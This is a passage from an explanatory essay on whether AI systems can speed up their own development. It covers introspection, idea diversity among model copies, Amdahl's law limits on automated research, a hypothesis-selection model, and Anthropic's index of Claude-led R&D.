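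Zhang and colleagues suggest that these systems lack *introspection*, the ability to simulate their own workings and predict the effect of a change. They compare this to von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that could become explosive. A lack of introspection could explain how a system might be generally capable but unable to start the self-improvement loop.

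Full introspection can't be necessary for every kind of AI progress, though. People have steadily improved AI by changing something, testing it and keeping what works, without being able to mentally simulate either their own brains or a large language model. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to complete and autonomous self-improvement, and a system that designs a successor by experiment might not need full introspection.

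The opposite case is a system that is generally capable but a poor inventor. It could write the code, run the experiments and summarise the literature, but it would have no useful ideas about what to try next. The self-improvement loop would stall because people would have to supply those ideas, and progress would depend on how quickly they could. The machine would still be extremely useful. This is close to the ceiling that Good described in 1962, and the rejected research projects in Kirgis's study look a little like it.

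If invention comes mainly from groups, the number of AI researchers and how well they share results may matter more than how clever each one is. A company that has trained one capable model can run thousands of copies. Good expected machines to exchange information so quickly that whether there were one or several would be a matter of definition. They would avoid the slow conversation that limits human committees.

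Copies also have the disadvantage of tending to have the same ideas. Even students who played the totem-pole game alone often began with the same combinations, and copies of one model would probably vary less than the students did. A thousand copies might therefore achieve much less than a thousand different researchers of equal ability. Developers could try to make the copies' ideas more varied by giving them different instructions, training or information, much as AlphaEvolve keeps separate populations of programs.

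Assumptions about inventive ability also affect predictions about who would control an intelligence explosion. If one mind's cleverness is decisive, the first laboratory to build such a mind might outpace everyone else, as Yudkowsky fears. Hanson expects progress to be spread across companies and countries, which is probably what would happen if it depends on a network of many contributors. A single company with a million cooperating copies of an AI falls between these cases, because it would have a large research community of its own but would still need chips, power and customers from outside.

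### The slowest part of research

Even rapid progress in most research tasks may have a limited effect if one task doesn't get faster. Liang compares this to *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing. If a share p of the work becomes N times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose that writing code and running experiments take 80 per cent of the time in AI research, and that AI makes them ten times faster. Choosing experiments and judging their results, which requires research taste, takes the remaining 20 per cent and doesn't speed up. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so research is about 3.6 times as fast. If writing code and running experiments took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so research could be at most five times as fast.

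| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share 10 times faster | That share 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The limit applies only while the abilities stay separate. If models that get better at coding also acquire good research taste, the remaining 20 per cent will speed up as well. Automation could therefore make research five times faster or a hundred times faster, depending on the disputed question of whether inventive ability is part of general intelligence.

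Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same amount of judgement as before. When experiments are slow and expensive, researchers think hard about which one to run. If experiments become cheap, they can run ten and keep the best, which replaces some of the judgement with trial and error. This would raise the limit on the overall speedup, at least for questions where a computer can score the results. Researchers will still have to choose large training runs carefully, because these may take months and cost a great deal.

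Reliability is another difficulty. Liang notes that an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. People then have to keep checking its work, even though it can do every step, so some work that seems automated may still take up researchers' time.

Experiments can also be the slowest part. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test. With probability β, a researcher picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise picks one at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

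β + (1 − β)r

If half of all hypotheses are productive, a researcher whose β is 0.9 makes progress only 1.7 times as fast as one whose β is 0.1, because random choices work quite well. If one in ten is productive, the better researcher is 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become extremely rare, this advantage approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two values of β.

The time each test takes also limits progress. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher that always chose correctly took about 9 units of time when tests were as quick as in software and 902 when each test took 100 times as long, a difference that no skill at choosing could remove.

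The model omits two important things that inventors do. They think of hypotheses nobody had listed, and they find quicker ways to test them, as the Wright brothers did with their wind tunnel. A more inventive machine might reduce the time per test, so Luuk's ceiling applies to skill at selection and may be far too low for inventive ability as a whole. But some tests have no obvious shortcut. For example, testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes about five years.

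### What AI companies' own research shows so far

AI companies now test the argument directly, because they use their models to build better models. Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures may be inaccurate, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

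However, Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Amdahl's law shows why the two results are compatible. If Claude had done its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Even working instantly, Claude would have had to take over at least half of the work to double the pace this way.

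The calculation is only a rough guide. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which would increase the effect, but supervising Claude takes people's time, which would reduce it. Much of the work Claude leads might be work nobody would have done otherwise, such as extra tests. A rising share would then mean more research in total without speeding up the important projects.

The index is some evidence that a model can take over much of research without being better than people at all of it. It doesn't yet show that the gains compound, which would require each model to improve its successor by at least roughly the same percentage as the previous model did. The six months of data cover too few generations to show whether this is happening. Anthropic and its competitors also spent heavily on computing and staff during this period, so even if progress had sped up, the models' own research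 would not necessarily have been the cause.

If the next few readings show Claude's share above 80 per cent and the pace of progress still hasn't doubled, something other than coding and running experiments probably limits AI research, perhaps research taste or computing power. To tell which, a laboratory could give some teams more computing power and let the model choose experiments for others, then compare how much each group improves the next model.
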